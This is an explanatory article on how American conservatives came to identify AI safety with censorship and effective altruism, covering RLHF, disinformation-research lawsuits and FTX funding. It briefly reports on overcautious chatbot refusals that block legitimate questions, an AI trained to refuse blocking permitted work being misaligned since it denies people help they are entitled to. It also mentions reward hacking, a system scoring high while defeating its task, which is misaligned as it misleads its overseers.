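# How American conservatives came to identify AI safety with censorship and effective altruism

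## Three kinds of work called AI safety

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, but people disagree about which harms count. Some mean mass death or the loss of human control over machines; others also include discrimination, false information and insulting language. In the United States the disagreement became political. Between 2022 and 2026, many conservatives and technology investors came to see the moderation of online speech, research on bias in AI and research on AI catastrophe as the work of one opponent, which they associated with censorship and with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that pays for much of the research on catastrophe. By September 2026 the Defense Department was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

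The three kinds of work began separately. Trust and safety is the work of setting and enforcing rules on what users may post on online platforms. At companies such as Facebook and YouTube, staff write the rules, software flags likely violations and reviewers decide the hard cases. Much of the work deals with spam, fraud, harassment and images of child abuse, and few people object to it. The political disputes are over hate speech and contested claims about elections and medicine. Platforms fund the work from their revenue because neglecting it drives away advertisers and exposes them to lawsuits. University groups and nonprofits, often funded by foundation or government grants, study online rumours and abuse and press for clearer rules, faster removal and access to platform data.

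AI ethics is work on discrimination, privacy, labour and accountability in AI systems already in use. According to *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists, it took shape in the mid-2010s, when researchers reported racial bias in facial recognition and in software used in criminal sentencing. Its main conference is FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. Its institutions include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after a dispute over a research paper ended her time at Google. Universities, technology companies and large foundations have funded the work. Its practitioners ask for audits, published information about training data, and a way for people turned down by a machine to learn why and appeal.

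Catastrophic-risk work is research and policy aimed at preventing mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task (reward hacking) and how people can supervise work too complex for them to check. The field includes nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its members typically want models tested for dangerous abilities before release and protected against theft, and some want a halt to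 building stronger ones. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen, whose employer receives grants from it, puts its spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million.

### Effective altruism

Open Philanthropy developed alongside effective altruism (EA), the attempt to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Effective altruists compared causes by how much good each dollar did, which led many of them to support malaria prevention and farm animal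 welfare. The movement spread through universities, online forums and Silicon Valley. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation.

Some members moved from malaria to AI by way of longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a leading moral priority. Some eight billion people are alive, so an action that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If a thousand people could yet be born for each one now living, and their lives count equally, the same action saves about eight million. Almost any charity does little good by comparison if the one-in-a-million figure means anything, but critics reply that nobody can estimate such a number. By 2019, Justen writes, the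 movement's leading thinkers held rogue AI to be the most pressing threat to human existence in the coming century. They had not always thought so. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and the foundation made AI risk a formal focus only in 2016. People can also fear AI without accepting longtermism, since anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten has reason enough to worry about people already alive.

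### A joke, a job and a pathogen

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke about a politician, a ranking of fifty job applicants, and instructions for making a virus spread more easily.

The joke is a familiar kind of problem for someone in trust and safety, who would ask whether it abuses its target for race or religion and whether the rule would treat a politician of the other party the same way. The virus request falls under any platform's ban on dangerous instructions. The same person would hardly notice the job ranking, because nobody is posting anything. An AI ethics researcher would start with the ranking and ask whether the model marks down applicants whose names suggest that they are black, or women with a gap in their employment, and whether a rejected applicant can find out. The joke matters to this researcher if the model mocks some groups more readily than others, and the virus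 may look like a distraction from harms that are already happening. Someone who works on catastrophic risk would be concerned almost entirely with the virus, since one success could kill a great many people. The joke would interest them only as a small test of whether developers can make a model follow instructions at all.

Journalists and companies have used the word "safety" for all of these. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) listed dangers that "safe AI" might cover: a machine plotting against humanity, accurate bioweapon instructions, wrong labels for toxic mushrooms and discrimination by skin colour. It described the term as referring first to extinction, then to bias in lending, hiring and policing, and then, after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, to the "guardrails" that limit what a chatbot will produce.

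### How developers teach a model to refuse

The guardrails did most to join the fields in the public's mind, because developers handle the three requests with the same tools.

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The model can then imitate a racist forum as easily as a textbook. The developer next writes a policy on what the model should and should not do, and turns it into guidelines for human raters, who compare several answers to the same request and choose the best. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), a critical study of this method, describes crd-workers ranking outputs by whether they are helpful, harmless and honest.

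From these choices the developer builds a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual version the scores have to fit this rule:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Human raters should prefer each of two answers half the time if their scores are equal, and should prefer an answer that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many companies also add output filters, separate programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to break a rule and block it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more people who want to poison someone, but it also blocks more biology students with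 legitimate questions.

In the example, raters prefer a refusal to the virus instructions, and a ranking based on experience to one that uses the applicants' sex. Those responses score higher, so the chatbot shifts toward them. If raters also prefer a polite refusal to a joke about one party's politicians, but enjoy the joke about the other's, the chatbot picks up a partisan lean that nobody wrote into the policy. The formula doesn't distinguish danger from offence. That distinction depends on the written policy and the raters' judgment, both of which belong to the company. An engineer who calls the procedure harm prevention and a user who calls it control over what the chatbot may say are therefore both describing it accurately. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, made this point from outside the conservative camp. "Alignment" means making AI systems do what people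 intend, and the essay argued that, for now, those people are private companies.

Paul Christiano, one of the chief architects of RLHF, saw the political danger early. He put the risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe at 10–20%, and in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022) he warned that companies were using alignment methods to make chatbots "extremely conservative and inoffensive", and that frustrated users might come to reject alignment itself. He defended alignment by separating the ability to steer a model from the choice of where to steer it. With good methods, one developer could allow sexual content or political opinions, another could forbid them, and customers could choose between them. A commenter objected that this choice would mean little if only a few firms could afford to train the best models and all of them trained in the same ideology. Christiano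 answered that competition would restrain them, and that a firm which put its own politics above its customers' wishes would make itself a target. Most of the later argument about speech is already present in this exchange. The objection is strong as long as few companies build the best models, but it is an argument against concentrated control more than against research on steering.

In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper accepted the warning about backlash but disputed that existential and near-term safety are separate. Casper has a reasonable technical argument, since the same method can make a model withhold a joke or information about a pathogen.

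### Rivals before they were allies

Conservatives later saw a single movement in people who often could not stand one another. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author, and they were furious. DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, and asked instead for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their complaint of "fearmongering and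 AI hype". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that AI ethics scholars and the catastrophic-risk camp made about each other. Ethics scholars accused the catastrophic-risk camp of drawing on a narrow set of well-off, highly educated white men, and of diverting money and officials' attention from people whom AI was already hurting. Some traced its ideas to eugenics. The catastrophic-risk camp replied that its critics used insults instead of arguments, and that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable ones was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The paper finds a factual disagreement underlying the dispute, since the catastrophic-risk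 camp expects machines that nobody can control and the ethics scholars think such machines are very unlikely in the foreseeable future. It also finds that both camps distrusted the AI companies and backed many of the same regulations. An opponent of regulation therefore had some reason to group them together.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignored each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as not engaging substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright, making up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers, and the attacks often concerned reward models and whose values they encode. These small counts are approximate, because a language model first sorted the papers and the researchers checked it partly by reading its explanations. Roytburg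 and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors classed in the same field. They classed authors by keywords, however, and about half of those with two or more papers matched keywords from both fields, which indicates that many researchers worked on both subjects.

The two camps also fought over the name. Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of the catastrophic-risk camp, writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that its members called their work "AI safety" until people with smaller concerns adopted the phrase. They switched to "AI alignment", but others adopted that too, and few took up Yudkowsky's later suggestion, "AI notkilleveryoneism". Sources differ on whether "AI safety" was originally theirs. Axios traces it to researchers worried about extinction, while ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* recalls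 an earlier use for practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Bristow and colleagues record an objection from ethics scholars that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a person whom the police wrongly single out because of a biased program is safe.

Some effective altruists expected the confusion to hurt them. *Public facing censorship is safety theater*, a post on the movement's main forum, argued that companies were blocking harmless requests to protect themselves from liability and calling it safety, and that the public would dismiss the whole field as a result. Its evidence was a handful of tweets. A commenter wrote that millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians already distrusted moderation by large technology companies, and would see AI safety as a way to automate "partisan censorship". The post's author thought this too narrow, because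 people on the left were just as annoyed when filters blocked sex education or gay and transgender subjects.

### The conservative camps

American conservatives were no more united than their opponents. The tech right consists of investors, founders and commentators allied with Donald Trump who favour fast AI development and light regulation. Its best-known figures are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Sacks, a Trump adviser, had left his post as the White House's AI "czar" by September 2026. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls this the smallest camp but says its money and access to the White House give it enormous influence. Its members regard delay as the main danger because it could postpone the cures and growth that AI might bring and weaken the United States in its contest with China.

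The populist right, which includes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and many religious conservatives, distrusts large technology companies and often wants to restrict AI. These populists fear for jobs, children and local communities, and Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", rule by a few rich firms. Free-market libertarians, at think tanks such as the Cato Institute, share the tech right's dislike of regulation but apply it more widely. They object when officials pressure platforms to remove posts and when conservative states order platforms to carry them. Most elected Republicans fall between these positions and are friendly to business, without firm views on AI.

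These camps wanted different things from AI policy, and they had encountered the term "safety" in different contexts. Investors and libertarians knew it mainly as an argument for regulating software. Populists had encountered it earlier, on social media, as the name of the department that took down posts.

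## 2020–2024: the campaign against disinformation research

Conservatives had complained about content moderation for years, and they complained more in 2020, when platforms began enforcing rules against false claims about COVID-19 and the presidential election. That October Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook limited the story's spread. The laptop turned out to be genuine. After the Capitol riot of January 2021 the largest platforms suspended Trump. Many conservatives concluded that the rules against misinformation were aimed at them. They looked for whoever had helped the platforms apply the rules, and found university researchers who were in regular contact with federal agencies.

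### The Election Integrity Partnership

The best-known of these researchers worked in the Election Integrity Partnership, a consortium of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a University of Washington research centre, the analytics firm Graphika and a laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. It began in July 2020, a hundred days before the election. The partnership's *EIP Final Report* says the idea came from four Stanford-funded student interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps states protect their voting systems. No federal agency was responsible for correcting false rumours about voting, and the First Amendment would probably have kept law enforcement from acting on rumours that Americans started. The students took the problem to the Observatory, which consulted CISA and assembled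 the partners. Private foundations supported the two university centres, and federal science grants partly funded some University of Washington researchers.

The partnership handled reports as tickets, like a software help desk. Analysts, often students, or outside tipsters opened the tickets, each of which could contain one post or hundreds of links. Junior analysts checked whether the material involved false voting instructions, attempts to deter voters, encouragement of fraud, or unsupported claims that the result was illegitimate. They also looked for a third-party fact-check, and found one for about 42% of the tickets they kept. Senior analysts traced the rumour's origin and spread. A manager then decided whether to publish something, keep watching or alert a platform.

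RealClearPolicy's *How the Federal-Private Speech Police Operated in 2020* (2023), a hostile account, puts the project's total at 639 tickets covering 4,784 links. ADN America, also critical, attributes about four in five tickets to the partnership's own analysts and 16% to a centre for election officials funded by the Department of Homeland Security. Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager at the time, reports in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (2026) that platforms took no detectable action on 65% of the links reported to them, labelled 21%, removed 13% and partly blocked 1%. At most, roughly 620 links were removed, and DiResta writes that these were mainly phishing and fake official accounts. She has an obvious interest in defending the project, but RealClearPolicy gives the same combined figure of 35% for labels, removals and partial blocks.

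### How the theory took shape

In April 2022, when few people outside the field knew of the partnership, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Officials said it would coordinate the department's existing work and have no power over speech. But its name was alarming, they had explained it badly, and its director, the researcher Nina Jankowicz, had cast doubt on the laptop story in 2020. Republicans called the board a Ministry of Truth. The department suspended it within three weeks and abolished it in August.

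Later that year Mike Benz, who had worked briefly in Trump's State Department, began writing about the partnership as a government plot. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, blames Benz for the claim that the partnership got 22 million tweets censored. The researchers had arrived at that number after the election by counting all the tweets about that year's most viral rumours. The count measured how widely the rumours had spread, so it is poor evidence that anyone suppressed them.

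In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, gave several journalists access to the company's internal messages. Their reports, the Twitter Files, showed staff arguing over the laptop story and the FBI sending lists of accounts for the company to review. Two of the journalists, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, took up the case against the researchers. In March 2023 they testified before a new House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio. Shellenberger described a "censorship-industrial complex" in his testimony.

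The phrase "censorship-industrial complex" adapts President Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex. According to the theory, government agencies that are barred from suppressing speech themselves encourage or pay universities and nonprofits to find objectionable posts and report them to the platforms, which take the posts down for fear of regulation. Republicans in Congress soon adopted the phrase, and the House Committee on Small Business (2024) put it in the title of a staff report. Jordan's subcommittee subpoenaed the researchers, published their tickets and finished in December 2024 with a report of 17,019 pages (Fox News, *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'*, 2024).

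### The conservative case

Conservatives started from a sound legal principle, that officials may not use a private company to suppress speech they could not lawfully suppress themselves. Officials may try to persuade the company but may not threaten it. Lawyers call this informal pressure jawboning. It is hard to police because even a polite request may sound like a threat when it comes from someone who can regulate the company.

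In 2021 White House staff pressed Facebook for months about posts on vaccines, while the administration talked publicly about revisiting the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post. Libertarian Guide's *The Supreme Court’s Dangerous Standing Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* quotes an official who told a platform that "removing bad information" was one of the "easy, low-bar things" it could do to make the White House think it was acting. Facebook's handling of the theory that the coronavirus escaped from a laboratory is more troubling. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy Dissent* (2024) that the company had demoted such posts since early in the pandemic, when Trump was president, and began removing them in February 2021, after tense conversations with the new administration. Several American intelligence agencies have since judged a laboratory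 leak the more likely origin, though without high confidence.

Executives later confirmed the pressure. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Jordan that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" over COVID-19 posts, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong in the letter, which Fox Business' *Meta CEO admits Biden-Harris admin pressured company to censor Americans* quotes at length. He also wrote that the decisions were Meta's own, including changes to enforcement made "in the wake of this pressure". In September 2025 lawyers for Google's parent company told Jordan that Biden officials had pressed it to remove COVID-19 videos that broke none of its rules, and called this unacceptable. They too said the company had set its policies independently. Google had good reason to please a Republican government by then, but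 Zuckerberg wrote his letter while Biden was still in office.

Federal judges had also taken the charge seriously. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the Biden administration in 2022, and on July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty barred much of the government from pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. Doughty wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved the most massive attack on free speech in the country's history. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals narrowed the order but accepted that pressure from some officials had probably led to "suppressing millions of protected free speech postings by American citizens".

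Critics used the researchers' own report against them. The researchers had described a job that the First Amendment made difficult for the government, consulted a government agency, and then done the job themselves. Fox News reported on emails that, in the House committee's view, showed that Homeland Security officials had helped create the partnership. NewsBusters' *Nothing to See Here!* objected that the partnership's list of "repeat spreaders" of misinformation was right-leaning, and that of the two national party committees, only the Democrats' had sent in tickets. Students decided which political claims deserved a platform's attention, and more than half of their tickets had no outside fact-check, so a reader could reasonably distrust the arrangement.

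### What the researchers' defenders reply

The researchers answered that they had also invited Republicans to send tickets, and that a neutral search for false claims of a stolen election in 2020 would mostly find Trump's supporters, because Trump and those close to him were making the claims. This explains much of the imbalance, but it does not mean conservatives had to trust the people who chose the subject and applied the definitions.

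The charge of government direction is weaker. In 2020 the agencies concerned answered to Trump, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which Congress had set up to counter foreign propaganda. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, released documents meant to prove that the center had used the partnership to censor Americans. DiResta checked the claim against records that Jordan's committee had published in 2023. The center had filed 15 tickets, 13 of which named a foreign state outlet or proxy. The partnership took nine of them to technology companies. None contained a government request to remove anything.

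Rogers focused on a ticket about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists planned for the days after the election. The State Department analyst who filed it had written that a possible connection to Americans prevented further investigation, but that foreign outlets were likely to spread the story. Rogers cited 475,581 related tweets as a sign of the operation's scale. That number, like the 22 million, came from the researchers' count of how widely rumours had spread.

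Reporting a post is also a form of speech. A university researcher who tells Facebook that a post breaks its rules has the same First Amendment rights as the person who wrote it, and Facebook may ignore them both. People can object to such researchers' influence, as they might object to any private pressure group's, but the Constitution offers no remedy unless officials were directing or coercing someone. The evidence for coercion is strongest where White House staff dealt directly with Facebook over vaccines, and researchers had little to do with those exchanges. Proponents of the theory of a censorship-industrial complex nevertheless used the exchanges as evidence against the researchers.

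### Murthy v. Missouri

The Missouri case reached the Supreme Court as Murthy v. Missouri, named for Biden's surgeon general. In June 2024 the Court threw out the injunction 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing, a person who sues must have suffered, or be about to suffer, an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Court did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment.

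The platforms had restricted the plaintiffs' posts, but the plaintiffs had sued the government and wanted an order about future conduct. To meet this test, they had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to at least one of the officials they had sued, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Past restrictions mattered only as evidence of future ones, and to use them a plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it.

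Most of the plaintiffs could not connect the restrictions they complained of to government pressure on the platform responsible. Three doctors had lost posts or accounts on Twitter and LinkedIn, but relied on White House messages to Facebook. Louisiana cited a state legislator's post about children and vaccines without saying when Facebook had acted on it. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun restricting Hines before nearly all of its exchanges with the White House. The pressure had also eased considerably by 2022, when Hines sued. An order against officials would have done little, since the platforms kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules after the government had lost interest.

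The majority accepted that officials had played a part in at least some moderation decisions, but also found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment. As the Council on Foreign Relations noted, Justice Amy Coney Barrett criticised the appeals court for relying on "clearly erroneous" findings by Doughty. Techdirt's scathing commentary, *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, gives an example of this kind of mistake: Doughty treated an angry White House email to Instagram as evidence of censorship, when its writer was complaining that Biden's account could not gain followers.

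Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have let Hines's suit proceed and thought the pressure on Facebook was probably unconstitutional. As the dissent recognized, officials' influence is hard to detect when a platform already moderates heavily, because outsiders cannot tell which posts it would have removed anyway, and the officials and the company hold the evidence. Zuckerberg's letter, which might have helped the plaintiffs, came two months after the ruling. Conservatives could fairly say that the Court had not cleared the Biden White House, though it had not found a censorship campaign either.

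### Lawsuits and research centres in 2026

The case returned to Doughty, but the defendant, the federal government, came to side with the plaintiffs after Trump took office in January 2025. Trump ordered an end to "federal censorship", and two plaintiffs, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, took posts in the health agencies they had sued or in the department that oversees them. The remaining parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026.

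The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the surgeon general's office, the Centers for Disease Control and CISA from threatening five platforms with punishment in order to suppress the plaintiffs' posts. It lasts ten years and covers nobody else's posts. Officials may still send platforms information and call posts false. The decree does not cover the White House, whose messages were the plaintiffs' best evidence. Sen. Eric Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. The parties agreed that the decree was not an admission of any allegation, but his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) announced a settlement that "concludes" the government censored Americans.

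A second settlement followed in April. Two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, had joined Texas in suing the State Department for supporting firms that rated news sites. Some of those firms had marked the outlets as unreliable. No court ruled on whether the department's support made the government responsible for the ratings, but the department agreed that until 2036 it would not fund or promote tools for suppressing or "fact-checking" Americans' lawful speech. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argues that a settlement proves little when the government's lawyers agree with the plaintiffs' account.

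In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the Observatory, its partners and several of their staff on behalf of Hines and Jim Hoft, the founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. Doughty heard this case too, and allowed the plaintiffs to search the researchers' files. Hines appeared in one ticket, which an analyst had marked as outside the project's scope. Nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit, and in some the researchers had recommended removal. Platforms sometimes acted and sometimes replied that the post broke no rule. On July 1, 2026 Doughty dismissed the suit, agreeing with the defendants that the search had confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for the claim that they had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiffs may file again.

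Stanford wound down the Observatory in 2024, after its director had left and DiResta had lost her research post there. The university denied that outside pressure was the cause and pointed to founding grants that were running out. DiResta blames the subpoenas and lawsuits, which cost Stanford millions of dollars to fight. Both explanations may be true, since it is hard to raise money for a centre under subpoena. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's authority lapse in late 2024, the State Department closed the center's successor office in April 2025, and the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for misinformation research that same month. The University of Washington's centre, however, continued to study rumours during the 2024 election.

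### A method, and its later use on AI

The campaign used tactics that anyone could repeat against another field, and critics later used some of them against groups that work on AI safety (here meaning catastrophic risk).

1. Map a network. Benz and the Twitter Files writers drew connections between agencies, universities, nonprofits and platforms. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, did the same for groups that want AI regulated.
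2. Trace its grants. Critics of the researchers looked for federal money. Critics of AI safety, including David Sacks, looked mainly at private money from Moskovitz's foundation.
3. Demand its correspondence. Jordan's subcommittee obtained thousands of documents from Stanford and questioned its staff for hours. His committee later asked AI companies about their contacts with Biden officials, but no AI safety group is known to have faced a comparable search of its files.
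4. Treat contact as coercion. A tip to a platform became evidence of a government order. Jordan's committee applied similar reasoning to the Biden administration's dealings with AI companies, where the suspected censors were officials and developers more than safety nonprofits.
5. Sue. America First Legal sued the researchers, and Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had criticised it. A federal judge dismissed X's claims, as the Knight First Amendment Institute reported. There is no known equivalent against an AI safety group.
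6. Cut funds. This worked on the State Department's center and on researchers with federal grants. It is a poor weapon against AI safety groups that live on private donations.

Critics of privately funded groups can instead challenge their tax exemptions or accuse them of acting for foreign governments. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. The larger efforts of 2026 had other targets. In a July letter, Rep. Gooden and five other House Republicans asked for an investigation of foreign-linked AI advocacy (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They named the network of Neville Roy Singham, a China-based businessman who funds far-left groups, but no AI safety organisation. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell,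 2026) reported a similar appeal to the tax authorities in September, over opposition to data centres.

The campaigns against disinformation researchers and effective altruists involved only some of the same people. Jordan led the House inquiries into both online speech and AI, and Fox News publicised the allegations in both. Benz, Taibbi and America First Legal did most to build the case against the disinformation researchers, while technology investors such as Sacks largely made the case against effective altruists. Musk does not fit in either group. In March 2023, while the Twitter Files were still coming out, he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development.

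## 2022–2023: effective altruism after FTX and the OpenAI board crisis

Before November 2022, few Americans outside universities and Silicon Valley had heard of effective altruism, which had played no part in the fight over disinformation research. That month Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and reporters covering the fraud explained that he claimed to have made his fortune in order to give it away. A year later, two OpenAI directors with ties to the movement voted to fire the head of the company, which makes ChatGPT.

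### Sam Bankman-Fried's money

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT in 2012 when William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, suggested that he "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. He joined the trading firm Jane Street, then in 2017 founded his own firm, Alameda Research, with colleagues and loans from the movement. He started FTX in 2019. By early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper and was promising to give nearly all of it away. Effective altruists held him up as proof that their career advice worked.

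In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, with William MacAskill as an adviser, to pay for work on the long-term future. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments, in fields that included pandemics, AI and the growth of effective altruism itself. It gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant out of language models. FTX entities also paid $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, and the company's bankruptcy lawyers later tried to trace that money. In September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger from AI.

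Bankman-Fried's political donations did more to shape his reputation among conservatives. He gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, nearly all of it openly to Democrats, which made him one of the party's largest donors. He later said he had given about as much to Republicans through channels that hide the donor's name. Another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, gave more than $20 million, mostly to Republicans, and pleaded guilty to conspiring to make illegal contributions. Little of the money went to causes related to AI. A group that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost an Oregon congressional primary, and the group's stated cause was preventing pandemics. Other donations were meant to help FTX get favorable cryptocurrency rules.

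On November 2, 2022, a trade website reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX itself had issued. A rival exchange announced it would sell its holdings of the token, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them, because about $8 billion of their money had gone to Alameda. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning grantees that many promised payments would probably never come. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded, said it would return $1.25 million.

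A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on November 2, 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon.

Some critics blamed effective altruism as well as Bankman-Fried. Many effective altruists compare actions by expected value, the kind of average used in the longtermist case for preventing extinction. In an interview in early 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance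 that anything survives them is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Someone who reasons this way about the world might well do the same with customers' deposits.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit his utilitarian outlook. MacAskill and other leaders replied, correctly, that they had always told people not to do harm for the greater good, including in print. But according to later press accounts, former colleagues had warned some of these leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018. The evidence therefore better supports the charge that leaders misjudged a donor than the claim that effective altruism teaches people to steal.

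### The stake in Anthropic

People came to cite one of Bankman-Fried's investments in arguments about AI. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of building AI safely. In April 2022, the company announced a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried, whose companies supplied $500 million. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Anthropic's valuation at the time as $3.4 billion, which implies a stake of almost 15%. The stake shrank to about 8% as Anthropic issued shares to later investors.

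In March 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million to buyers including Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds managed by Fidelity, Unchained reported. It sold the last 15 million shares for a little over $450 million. Haqshanas, in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*, put the total at about $1.3 billion, a profit of roughly $800 million. The proceeds helped repay FTX's creditors.

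Conservative writers returned to Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic in 2026, when the company was calling for regulation. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) said that much of Anthropic's original funding came from the round in which his companies invested, and that the groups now pushing for AI rules were "a clan" that only pretended to be independent. Strom is right about the money, since Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about 70% of the $704 million Anthropic had announced by the spring of 2022, including $124 million raised in 2021. The claim of lasting influence is much weaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the shares carried no votes and no board seat, and FTX's estate had sold all of them by the time Strom wrote. By the autumn of 2023, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion, eight times what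 FTX had put in.

### The fellows in Washington

When Congress began work on AI legislation in 2023, very few of its staff understood the technology, and outside groups offered to help. On October 13, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

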